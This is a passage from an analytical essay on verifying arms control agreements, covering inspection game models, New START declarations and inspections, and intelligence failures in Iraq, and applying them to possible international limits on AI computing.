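Here λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the surplus that the deal creates, which the watcher can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the arming state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

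Suppose λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 10 (all invented). If the weapon is worth 50, the minimum detection rate is 33% per period, so intelligence with a 40% rate can support a deal without inspections. If the weapon is worth 70, the minimum rises to 56%. Intelligence alone then falls short, but the 58% rate from the earlier example is just enough. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the *transparency requirement*.

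The *security requirement* sets a maximum on monitoring. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. The arming state foresees this and refuses inspections. Suppose inspectors learn that much at any detection rate above 60%. A deal is still possible when the weapon is worth 70. When it is worth 80, the transparency requirement is 67%, so no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

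Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some imperfect level of it would always be enough to support a deal. In their model, imperfect detection alone therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but an agreement can fail when the monitoring it needs exposes too much other information.

The model also complicates the choice between an agreement and intelligence alone, because a closed deal is an agreement monitored only by national intelligence. It provides no extra information, but it may be worth signing for the restraint it brings. Coe and Vaynman give an example from between the world wars. France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose British weaknesses, and the powers never agreed on general limits. They did limit the building of large warships, which their spies could count without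 inspections.

Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms and the running costs of monitoring. Their evidence covers arms races that make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but it comes from only three settings, chosen for their variety: the interwar powers, the Cold War and Iraq after 1990. There are also other explanations for each failure.

The severity of the conflict depends partly on how low a treaty sets its limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less close monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less to a state that already has a hundred. Fetter and Garwin, by contrast, point out that bans are easier to verify. A single sighting is stronger evidence of a violation under a ban, although missing one weapon also does more harm.

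### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the conflict between transparency and security most severe. It scores 24 military technologies on two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and a state needs more monitoring to detect violations when it is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a highly integrated technology see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

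| | Narrow uses | Many uses in the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on national intelligence or limited access |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and most space weapons: almost no agreements |

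Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The pattern fits their theory well, although they scored the technologies themselves and some cells contain only a few.

A technology can also move between cells. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military and civilian rockets looked too similar. By the 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets launched from pads above ground, and the two countries reached agreements. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change helped make agreement possible, independently of better satellites.

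AI computing looks close to the dead zone, since the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military planning system. But Vaynman and Volpe did not test this case directly, because they excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, from their data. Most of those technologies would fall in the dead zone and have no agreements limiting them, but Vaynman and Volpe think states also had little to gain from such limits.

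Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large training cluster is easier to find than a fermenter because it draws a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Judging what goes on inside the cluster is much harder than finding it. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting the size of training runs rather than their purpose. Inspectors would then not need to tell military runs from civilian ones, though they would still be inside buildings that contain many other secrets.

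### Daley's feedback loop

Coe and Vaynman treat how much monitoring reveals as fixed by the weapon and the country. Daley argues that in AI the two sides' reactions could make the problem worse. When a state restricts access for fear of spying, opponents of the agreement in the rival state use the remaining doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

AI itself could extract more secrets from the monitoring data. Even from a series of bare compliance reports, an analyst might infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with satellite images, hiring records and power use. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might extract from data stored today. A technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it improves detection but also reduces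 how much access the inspected state can safely allow.

Daley does not estimate how strong each step is, and the loop need not keep escalating. If each round of doubt leads to a smaller demand than the last, the access demanded would settle at some level. The loop is fatal to an agreement only if the demands keep growing or that level is more than the inspected state will accept.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a state is complying without exposing related secrets. A chip might produce cryptographic proof of how much computing it had done without disclosing the training process. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of such secrets in six limited verification tasks, but says that nobody has shown filterability for a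 whole agreement facing a hostile state. Filterability also cannot limit what the rival's intelligence services work out from other sources.

Filterability addresses the fear of spying. To counter the political use of doubt, Daley separately proposes that the two sides test possible evasion methods together before negotiating positions harden. They would agree on threat models in advance and have the results independently replicated. A group of scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. An AI version would have to work much faster and keep revising what it measures, because a model can gain abilities from more computing power at the time of use, without a new training run.

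### Gan's model of a pause

So far the state has had a fixed amount of time to detect a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) lets that time shrink. Gan models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but keep building data centers, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more computing power, so it reaches the leader's level sooner. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's program. Gan counts the window from the start of the cheating, so detection has to happen within it. The window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two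 countries stays the same.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. Since 0.6 is less than 1.0, a country that misses a violation is worse off than it would have been with no agreement.

If the other side detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 over cooperation if it isn't detected in time and loses 1.5 if it is. By the inspection game's formula, a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or 32%, is enough to deter it.

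The burden of monitoring also can't exceed the benefit of cooperating. Gan measures monitoring by how often it would expose a secret program, and assumes that an average rate of one finding a month would lower each country's payoff by 27 units. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, so neither country would accept monitoring that averages more than about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, it takes 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. The agreement can therefore hold only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which in the example is until month 18.9.

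The date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring and to how quickly the leader can restart:

| Cost of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

The model stops applying at 31.8 because, from then on, the pause would end on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that point. "Supportable" is also a modest claim, because a race remains an equilibrium at every date.

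Gan doesn't separate inspections from national intelligence, but the model can be run with the earlier detection rates. If detection is equally likely at any time, intelligence that detects 40% of secret programs in a year reaches 32% in about 9 months. A pause that relied on intelligence alone would then deter cheating until about month 10. With inspections, the yearly rate is 58%, so detection reaches 32% in 5.3 months and deterrence lasts until about month 26. In this invented case, the added information allows about 16 more months of pause, if both countries are willing to pay for the inspections.

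In the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter the follower from cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if the two countries put their whole gain from cooperation into monitoring, they would have only a 49% chance of detecting cheating at the start of the pause. The agreement works in the model because the follower decides that cheating isn't worth the risk, but a reckless or mistaken government might decide otherwise.

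The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan tries a version in which governments account for the catastrophe risks from a separate simulation, which are 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if both pause for the full 36 months. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then be sustained, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

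Closer rivals have less time to start an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the baseline cost, but one could at half that cost. Terms that make cooperation more valuable give the rivals more time. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and they can verify it, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

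### Which inputs are assumed

Most of the inputs to Gan's model are assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which help determine the four payoffs. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power, and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes a five-year pause. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, but in the simulation a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced level first.

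The cost of monitoring covers only resources and leaves out the harm from what inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. Including that harm would make the last supportable date earlier, perhaps even before the start.

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the date. In every variation that starts with a response window, the window is shorter after two years, but the last supportable date ranges from never to the end of the model's range. The other models are also more reliable on direction than on specific values. A larger penalty reduces the detection needed to deter a rival, and a more tempting violation increases it, whatever the units. None of the models can be used to estimate how large the penalty for cheating on an AI agreement would be, how much a secret program would gain, or how many secrets an inspection would expose.

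## Nuclear arms limits with and without treaty data

The United States has monitored Soviet and Russian missiles by satellite under several treaties of varying strictness and during some periods with no treaty data. Comparing these periods comes closest to measuring how much information treaties add to national intelligence, although the intelligence needed for a definitive answer is still classified.

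### The SALT rules on interference and concealment

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement limited offensive missile launchers. Neither provided for on-site inspections, so each side relied on national technical means alone to verify the other's compliance.

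Both agreements did contain rules protecting that kind of monitoring. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, set out their wording during the debate over New START. Neither side was to interfere with the other's satellites or other sensors, or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded checks on the agreement.

The first rule keeps the satellites working. The second changes what their photographs mean. Suppose that with no rule, half of all honest missile sites have roofs over their silos to keep out the weather, and 90% of cheating sites have them. A roof is then weak evidence, and seeing one raises a 10% suspicion of cheating to only 17%. Now suppose that a ban on concealment leads honest sites to take their roofs down until only 5% still have one, while 60% of cheating sites keep theirs. Seeing a roof now raises the suspicion from 10% to 57%.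 A cheater can avoid that suspicion by removing the roof, but then the satellite can see the silo. (All these numbers are invented.)

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement monitored only by intelligence provides no extra information. The SALT rule against deliberate concealment shows how a real agreement can provide some without inspectors. But the rule did not require either side to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a country that had always roofed its silos could keep doing so. The two sides could also argue about whether concealment was deliberate, and the rule did nothing to reveal a site so well hidden that analysts never noticed it.

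Few treaties have such clauses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis of Uppsala University's arms control database, counted 10 bans on interference and 7 on concealment across 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All of these bans were in agreements between two states. But Krepon's list includes two treaties with many members, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban, so the database may omit some clauses or classify them differently.

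Treaties with stronger monitoring have also become rare. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) used the same database to examine 128 agreements signed since 1817 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

### New START's declarations, notifications and inspections

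Later treaties included inspections. Senator Richard Lugar, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, put the number under the 1991 START treaty (START I) at 600. New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

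Twice a year, each side had to declare its total number of deployed warheads, with separate figures for land-based and submarine-based missiles and for each missile base. Between these updates, it had to notify the other side of changes. Russia had five days to report that a missile had entered or left deployment, and had to give 48 hours' notice before a new long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk. The Arms Control Association (2010), a Washington group that supported the treaty, explained that analysts use such notices to decide where to point their satellites. A satellite that photographs a missile leaving the factory without notice has also recorded a violation. The earlier probability calculations allowed for an agreement that damages a state's own intelligence, but this one improved it.

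*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) reports that Russia and the United States exchanged more than 3,000 notifications in the treaty's first three years. Every missile and bomber also had a *unique identifier*, a serial number that inspectors could read on the weapon and match against the notifications. Paula DeSutter, the State Department's top verification official under George W. Bush, mocked this as "verification by paint" in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010). She pointed out that each side applied its own numbers, that satellites couldn't read them and that nothing would reveal a duplicate. Four years later, Ifft reported that the numbers were helping inspectors keep track of the weapons. The two views are compatible, because a painted number can help inspectors track honestly declared weapons and still be far easier to forge than the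 tags that Fetter and Garwin proposed.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two). Ifft reports that both sides used their full quotas. Either side could also raise doubts about compliance in a commission that was to meet twice a year. The treaty gave the United States the right to demand an explanation from Russia, a right that a spy service does not have. Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, counted it among the treaty's tools in her written testimony to the Senate in 2026.

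### Counting warheads under a nose cone

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. *The Aftermath*, a Federation of American Scientists review of what New START's expiry could lead to, estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. Russia could do this without adding missiles, so the number of launchers would not change.

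The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how a Type One inspection checks the hidden number of warheads on deployed missiles. The host first declares how many warheads are on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then choose one missile and count its warheads by eye. Because the host must declare every figure before it knows which missile the inspectors will choose, any false figure could be exposed.

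In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), Bryan Smith, who had analyzed the treaty for Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that New START's inspections cannot verify its limit of 1,550 warheads. He calculates that ten inspections a year cover only 2–3% of the force. Neither finding a missile with too many warheads nor completing ten clean inspections would prove whether Russia had exceeded the total.

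A random sample can provide strong evidence against large violations, though Smith is right that neither result is proof. Suppose that Russia has 400 deployed missiles and that ten chosen at random all match their declarations. If Russia had lied about 26% of its missiles, the chance of ten matches would be only 5%. Two extra warheads on each of those missiles would put Russia about 208 warheads above its declared total. After 100 clean inspections over ten years, the same 5% chance would correspond to lying about roughly 3% of missiles, or 24 extra warheads, provided that the cheating went on throughout. As in Oelrich's example, a small violation could still escape a single year's inspections.

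Real inspections are less tidy than this. The host could cover the warheads, and during START I the State Department complained that some Russian covers were too large to allow a proper count. Inspectors also choose a base before they choose a missile, which gives the host time to move something. *New START* (2010), a Heritage Foundation critique by a group of former officials and analysts, notes that the new treaty gave the host 24 hours to prepare a site, up from nine under START I.

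DeSutter similarly objected that inspectors who found six warheads where they had expected two would learn nothing about any other missile. The inspection would not reveal the total, but under the treaty the host has already declared a number for that particular missile, so a mismatch would show that the declaration was false. Smith himself recommended that the United States treat any such mismatch as a violation of the warhead limit. If a country declared a list of its data centers, a single observation could likewise show that the list was false.

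### What Washington knew when the data stopped

American access to Russian data changed in December 2009, February 2011, March 2020 and February 2023.

| Period | Russian declarations and notifications | American inspections in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to February 2011 | None | None |
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Up to 18 a year |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Yes | None |
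| February 2023 to February 2026 | None, though New START was still in force | None |
| Since February 2026 | None, and no treaty | None |

The first gap in treaty data came when START I expired before its successor was ready. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in June 2010 that without New START "we would rapidly lose insight" into Russian developments, and that planning would become more complex and costly. James Clapper said in the same debate that the country was better off with the treaty. Both men had access to the secret intelligence, but they also served an administration that was trying to get the treaty ratified, and Chilton was making a prediction. Neither published an estimate of what the United States had already missed.

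The data that followed suggest Washington had missed little. Figures that the Federation of American Scientists published in 2014 imply that Russia started under New START with about 1,537 counted warheads on 521 launchers, already within the treaty's limits. Washington could be confident of that only once Russia had resumed its declarations.

In the second gap, only the inspections stopped. The two countries suspended them by mutual agreement in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and they never resumed. Russia went on sending data during these three years, but the public record doesn't allow a precise comparison of declarations with and without inspections. The State Department regarded Russia as violating the treaty from 2022 because Russia would not let inspectors back in.

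In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. Russia stopped its declarations and notifications on February 28, and the United States then withheld its own. This gap in treaty data is the most informative one because the State Department still had to report to Congress on whether Russia was complying.

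In its report on 2024, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but it couldn't determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads. Russia had probably been close to that limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department said it had lost the baseline for its estimates, which consisted of missile-by-missile figures at each base and the chance to check them on up to ten missiles a year. National technical means could not supply this information on their own. The department acknowledged that some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained even with inspections and data.

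A year later the department went slightly further, telling Congress that Russia had "likely exceeded" the limit toward the end of 2025, though again not on a large scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) quotes this report. The department did not determine in either of its reports that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

The loss of treaty data therefore looks fairly small by the standard of effective verification. Three years after the last declaration, American intelligence agencies could apparently still rule out a militarily significant violation. They had also noticed signs of a minor one, and the Federation of American Scientists stresses that the first such finding came from national technical means. But the United States could no longer say whether Russia was above or below the limit. Changes in the count can be hard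 to interpret even with good data. In the six months to early 2014, Russia's declared count rose from 1,400 to 1,512, which the Federation attributed to ordinary fluctuation as missiles moved in and out of deployment. Without declarations, analysts cannot easily tell a fluctuation of that size from the start of a buildup.

Intelligence alone looks better here than it would without any agreement, for two reasons. American analysts were still using what they had learned from decades of inspections and 12 years of New START declarations, and such knowledge goes out of date only gradually. Russia also said it was keeping to the limits, and seems to have come close to doing so. Nobody has tested whether the United States would promptly notice Russia adding several hundred warheads to existing missiles.

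Officials also disagreed about how much satellites could confirm. Two days before New START expired, Rose Gottemoeller testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026) that the treaty had kept Russia within its limits despite the suspension, and that national technical means had confirmed the deployments. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with the department's finding that Russia had likely exceeded the warhead limit. She argued for extending the limits for one year without inspections, which makes sense only if satellites can monitor compliance well enough. At the same hearing, Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, opposed an extension unless Russia restored verification, as the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* reports.

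Russia's refusal to cooperate under New START was itself informative. DeSutter had predicted in 2010 that the United States would rarely be able to accuse Russia of cheating, because the treaty gave it so little basis for doing so. For 2024 the State Department listed five violations, all of which it could identify without secret intelligence: Russia had refused inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and talks on sharing missile-test data. Without the treaty, Russia's silence about its missiles would have been normal. The silence was still ambiguous, because Russia had given a political reason for it and might have done the same even if it had nothing to hide.

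### Since the expiry

New START ended on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". A few days later, Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as Washington did. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported in August that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject. The treaty still had no successor in November, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

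Little public evidence shows what Washington has lost since then. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said Russia had around 2,600 strategic warheads. That figure includes warheads in storage, so it can't show whether Russia has more than 1,550 deployed. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025, but outside estimates don't necessarily follow the treaty's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead.

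Outsiders will also find it harder to follow the subject. New START's ratification terms required the annual compliance reports, and the State Department published an unclassified version of each. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, warns in *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* that the reports will lapse unless Congress requires something similar. If intelligence has become worse since February, the public may be slow to find out.

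Data had already stopped flowing when New START expired, so the expiry mainly affected legal obligations, including the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites. Krepon had warned in 2010 that, without New START, such bans would depend on a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, which either side can decline to renew every five years, and on two treaties that Russia might abandon. Of those two, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) collapsed in 2019, and Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

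### The critics' comparison with START I

DeSutter, the Heritage group and Smith all argued that New START gave Washington less information than START I had. Much of their case is correct. START I required each side to broadcast the *telemetry* from its missile tests, the technical readings a missile transmits in flight, and to hand over recordings. It also restricted encryption of these signals. New START required the two sides to exchange telemetry for at most five launches a year, and the Heritage group expected Russia to choose tests of old missiles. New START also ended the stationing of American inspectors outside the Votkinsk factory, where they had counted the mobile missiles coming out. Smith thought ending this monitoring was a false economy. Under the INF treaty, monitoring at Votkinsk and at an American plant in Utah had cost the United States $12.4 million a year.

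DeSutter adds some evidence of what American intelligence agencies valued. During the Bush administration, she wanted a future treaty to keep START I's telemetry rules but exempt tests of missile defenses. The agencies resisted even that exemption for months because they feared losing too much data. This is her own recollection, but the positions agencies take inside the government are in some ways better evidence than their directors' statements when a president wants a treaty ratified.

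Smith's most interesting argument is that the choice of limit affects how much inspection a treaty needs. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, based on what it could carry. If a type counted as ten, 50 such missiles counted as 500 warheads, however many were actually on board. American satellites could check that total for missiles in silos and submarines, though mobile missiles were harder to count. New START limited the warheads actually loaded, which satellites can't count, so it created a need for inspectors that the older rule had largely avoided. It also let a missile built for ten warheads count as one if it carried only one, which left room to add nine more in a crisis. Under the older rule, however, removing warheads from missiles didn't lower a country's count.

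Negotiators can therefore choose a limit that intelligence agencies can check. This reduces the need for inspections, but also how much information they would add.

Supporters of New START replied that inspectors now had about 35 sites to cover rather than 70, and that one Type One visit accomplished what had taken two under the old rules. But both sides were comparing New START with START I, which was no longer in force by 2010. Senators were choosing between New START and no treaty, and without a treaty there would be no inspections or telemetry, rather than 18 inspections and telemetry from five launches. Smith summarized the State Department's defense as a claim that the treaty was better than no treaty, and he regarded this as an evasion. Under the baseline standard, that comparison is the right test, though passing it doesn't establish its supporters' further claim that the treaty was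 "effectively verifiable".

Some of the critics' arguments still hold when the alternative is no treaty. DeSutter warned that if people misunderstood how weak the verification was, the treaty would give them a false sense of security, and they would pursue other protections less urgently. That would be a form of cover, but there is little sign of it in the later history of New START, since the State Department repeatedly refused to certify Russian compliance and made its doubts public. Smith notes, however, that Russia was secretly preparing its violation of the INF treaty while the Senate was debating New START.

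Critics could also say that the United States might get a stronger treaty by holding out. Krepon answered in 2010 that renegotiation would take years, with no inspections in the meantime. In 2026 the United States did hold out for something better, and *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) calls this the right decision. Ten months later, the United States has no agreement. However, it passed up only a promise to keep the limits, with no data or inspections. Accepting would have preserved some restraint but given the United States almost no new information.

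### Paying for uncertainty

A government that doesn't know what its adversary has can't rule out the more frightening possibilities, and may spend heavily to guard against them even if the adversary never cheats. Panda (2026) argues that good verification helps governments avoid this worst-case planning in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon to bring nuclear experience to people working on AI verification. Gottemoeller told the Senate much the same about nuclear forces.

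Suppose American planners believe Russia has 1,500 to 1,600 deployed warheads if they have its declarations, and 1,500 to 2,200 if they don't. The most likely figure might be the same in both cases. But without declarations, planners who want to match the top of the range would prepare for 600 more warheads, and Russian planners who saw those preparations might then load more of their own. As discussed earlier, a signal has value only if it changes a decision, so a declaration that merely confirms what analysts already suspected can be valuable if it lets a government cancel a program.

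Nobody has shown how much of this has happened since 2023. American proposals for a larger arsenal also respond to China's buildup, which New START never covered. Some of the preparations follow from losing the limits rather than the data, so better information about Russia wouldn't necessarily have stopped them. In July 2025, for example, Congress provided $62 million toward reopening submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with the treaty, with work to start after it expired.

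### Monitoring without inspectors

Because Russia now opposes intrusive inspections, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a system without them, called "cooperative technical means". The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume declarations and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each would also show its weapons to the other's satellites on request. For example, a crew might open a silo's doors as a satellite passed over to show whether a missile was inside. Mobile launchers and bombers could have markings large enough to read from space.

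START I provides a precedent. Each side could ask the other, seven times a year, to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open.

Warheads are again the hardest part. The proposal offers two ways to deal with them. One is to assign a fixed number to each type of missile, much as START I did. Smith, a leading critic of New START, recommends a similar rule, although the proposal comes from a group that supports arms control. The other is to uncover a missile's warheads during a satellite pass. The satellite couldn't distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, but it could establish a maximum number. To test a declaration, the watching side would have to choose the missile after the host had declared its numbers, as in a Type One inspection. Otherwise the host could prepare one missile that matched its declaration and display only that one.

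The proposal would leave more doubt than New START did, which the Federation accepts in exchange for something easier to negotiate. It could also ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because satellite images of an open silo reveal much less about the rest of the base than inspectors would learn by walking through it. Neither government has agreed to try it.

### From missile silos to data centers

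Satellites can show a data center and its growth but not the number of chips inside, just as they cannot show the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. Declared chip numbers, with random checks of a few racks, could work much as New START's warhead counts did. The SALT rules against interfering with the other side's monitoring could also carry over. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to do some of the monitoring of AI computing themselves, by watching power use or tracking chips, and suggest that a treaty should forbid members to obstruct it.

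The comparison fails because AI chips, unlike warheads, have many purposes. The speed of change also differs. The United States would need many months to load extra warheads across its submarine fleet, because each boat has to return to port, so last month's count is still a fair guide to this month's force. A cluster can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run as soon as someone starts a different program, with no change to the chips an inspector counted the day before.

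## Inspectors' findings compared with intelligence estimates in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

American estimates of Russia's warheads are hard to check because nobody outside Russia knows the true number. Investigators eventually learned most of the truth about Iraq's weapons programs. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned the people who had run the programs. Charles Duelfer, the group's last leader, published its findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004). Those findings make it possible to check what intelligence agencies and international inspectors had each concluded about Iraq's nuclear program.

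| | US intelligence | International inspectors | What investigators later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990 | No coordinated program detected; a bomb unlikely before the late 1990s | All declared material in place | A large secret program, much closer to a bomb |
| October 1997 | No firm evidence of a restart, but one might have begun | No sign that Iraq could still make bomb material | The program had ended in 1991 |
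| October 2002 to March 2003 | Iraq was rebuilding its program | No evidence of a revival | Iraq had not restarted the program |

The inspectors in the table worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The American estimates come from *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), in which a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb described the secret assessments it had read.

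### Iraq before 1991

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, fearing that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq then began trying to enrich uranium in secret, while the IAEA went on visiting its declared nuclear sites about twice a year. The inspectors confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was still there. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site they were visiting, in undeclared buildings that they did not enter. The inspections tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. According to Baker, the agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

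Foreign intelligence did little better. When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the US Air Force's official study of the campaign, reported that inspectors later found more than twenty. The target list grew during the war, and bombs hit nearly all the key facilities, but inspectors afterwards still found a far larger program than any intelligence agency had expected.

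Inspectors and intelligence agencies shared a blind spot because neither had anyone inside Iraq's undeclared buildings. One of Iraq's main enrichment methods also used electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts were looking for.

### Inspectors with exceptional powers, 1991 to 1998

The ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council imposed in April 1991 allowed inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq and destroy any banned weapons they found. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments passed intelligence to both, and the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane.

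Inspectors made their first big discovery in less than three months. A defector had described Iraq's secret enrichment work, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving large pieces of equipment between sites. In late June inspectors reached a military base just as trucks were leaving with the equipment, and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The inspectors needed the satellite images to know which base to visit, but the images alone might not have established what the equipment was. Faced with the evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run a large enrichment program. But Silberman and Robb note that it still didn't fully declare its work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries use to enrich uranium.

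Inspectors in Iraq had the right to go anywhere but still did not find everything. Iraq hid a large collection of documents and equipment for four years, and inspectors obtained it only after Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan in 1995. Most of what Iraq had hidden, though, was left over from an old program. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had stopped trying to make nuclear weapons in 1991.

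The most direct comparison dates from October 1997, when the IAEA told the Security Council it saw no indication that Iraq still had the physical capability to produce useful amounts of bomb material. American agencies estimated that same month that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but they couldn't tell whether that period had already begun. The inspectors' finding was more definite and turned out to be right. The American analysts had also seen the inspectors' reports, and would probably have been even less certain without them.

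The inspections also exposed Iraqi secrets unrelated to banned weapons. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams, as Iraq had long alleged. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that a state will refuse inspections that reveal too much about its defenses. Iraq could not refuse in 1991, after losing a war, but by 1998 it was blocking the inspectors' work. The inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

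### The wrong estimate of October 2002

After the inspectors left Iraq, the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own there reporting on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A senior policymaker told the Silberman-Robb commission that intelligence on Iraq "was running on fumes".

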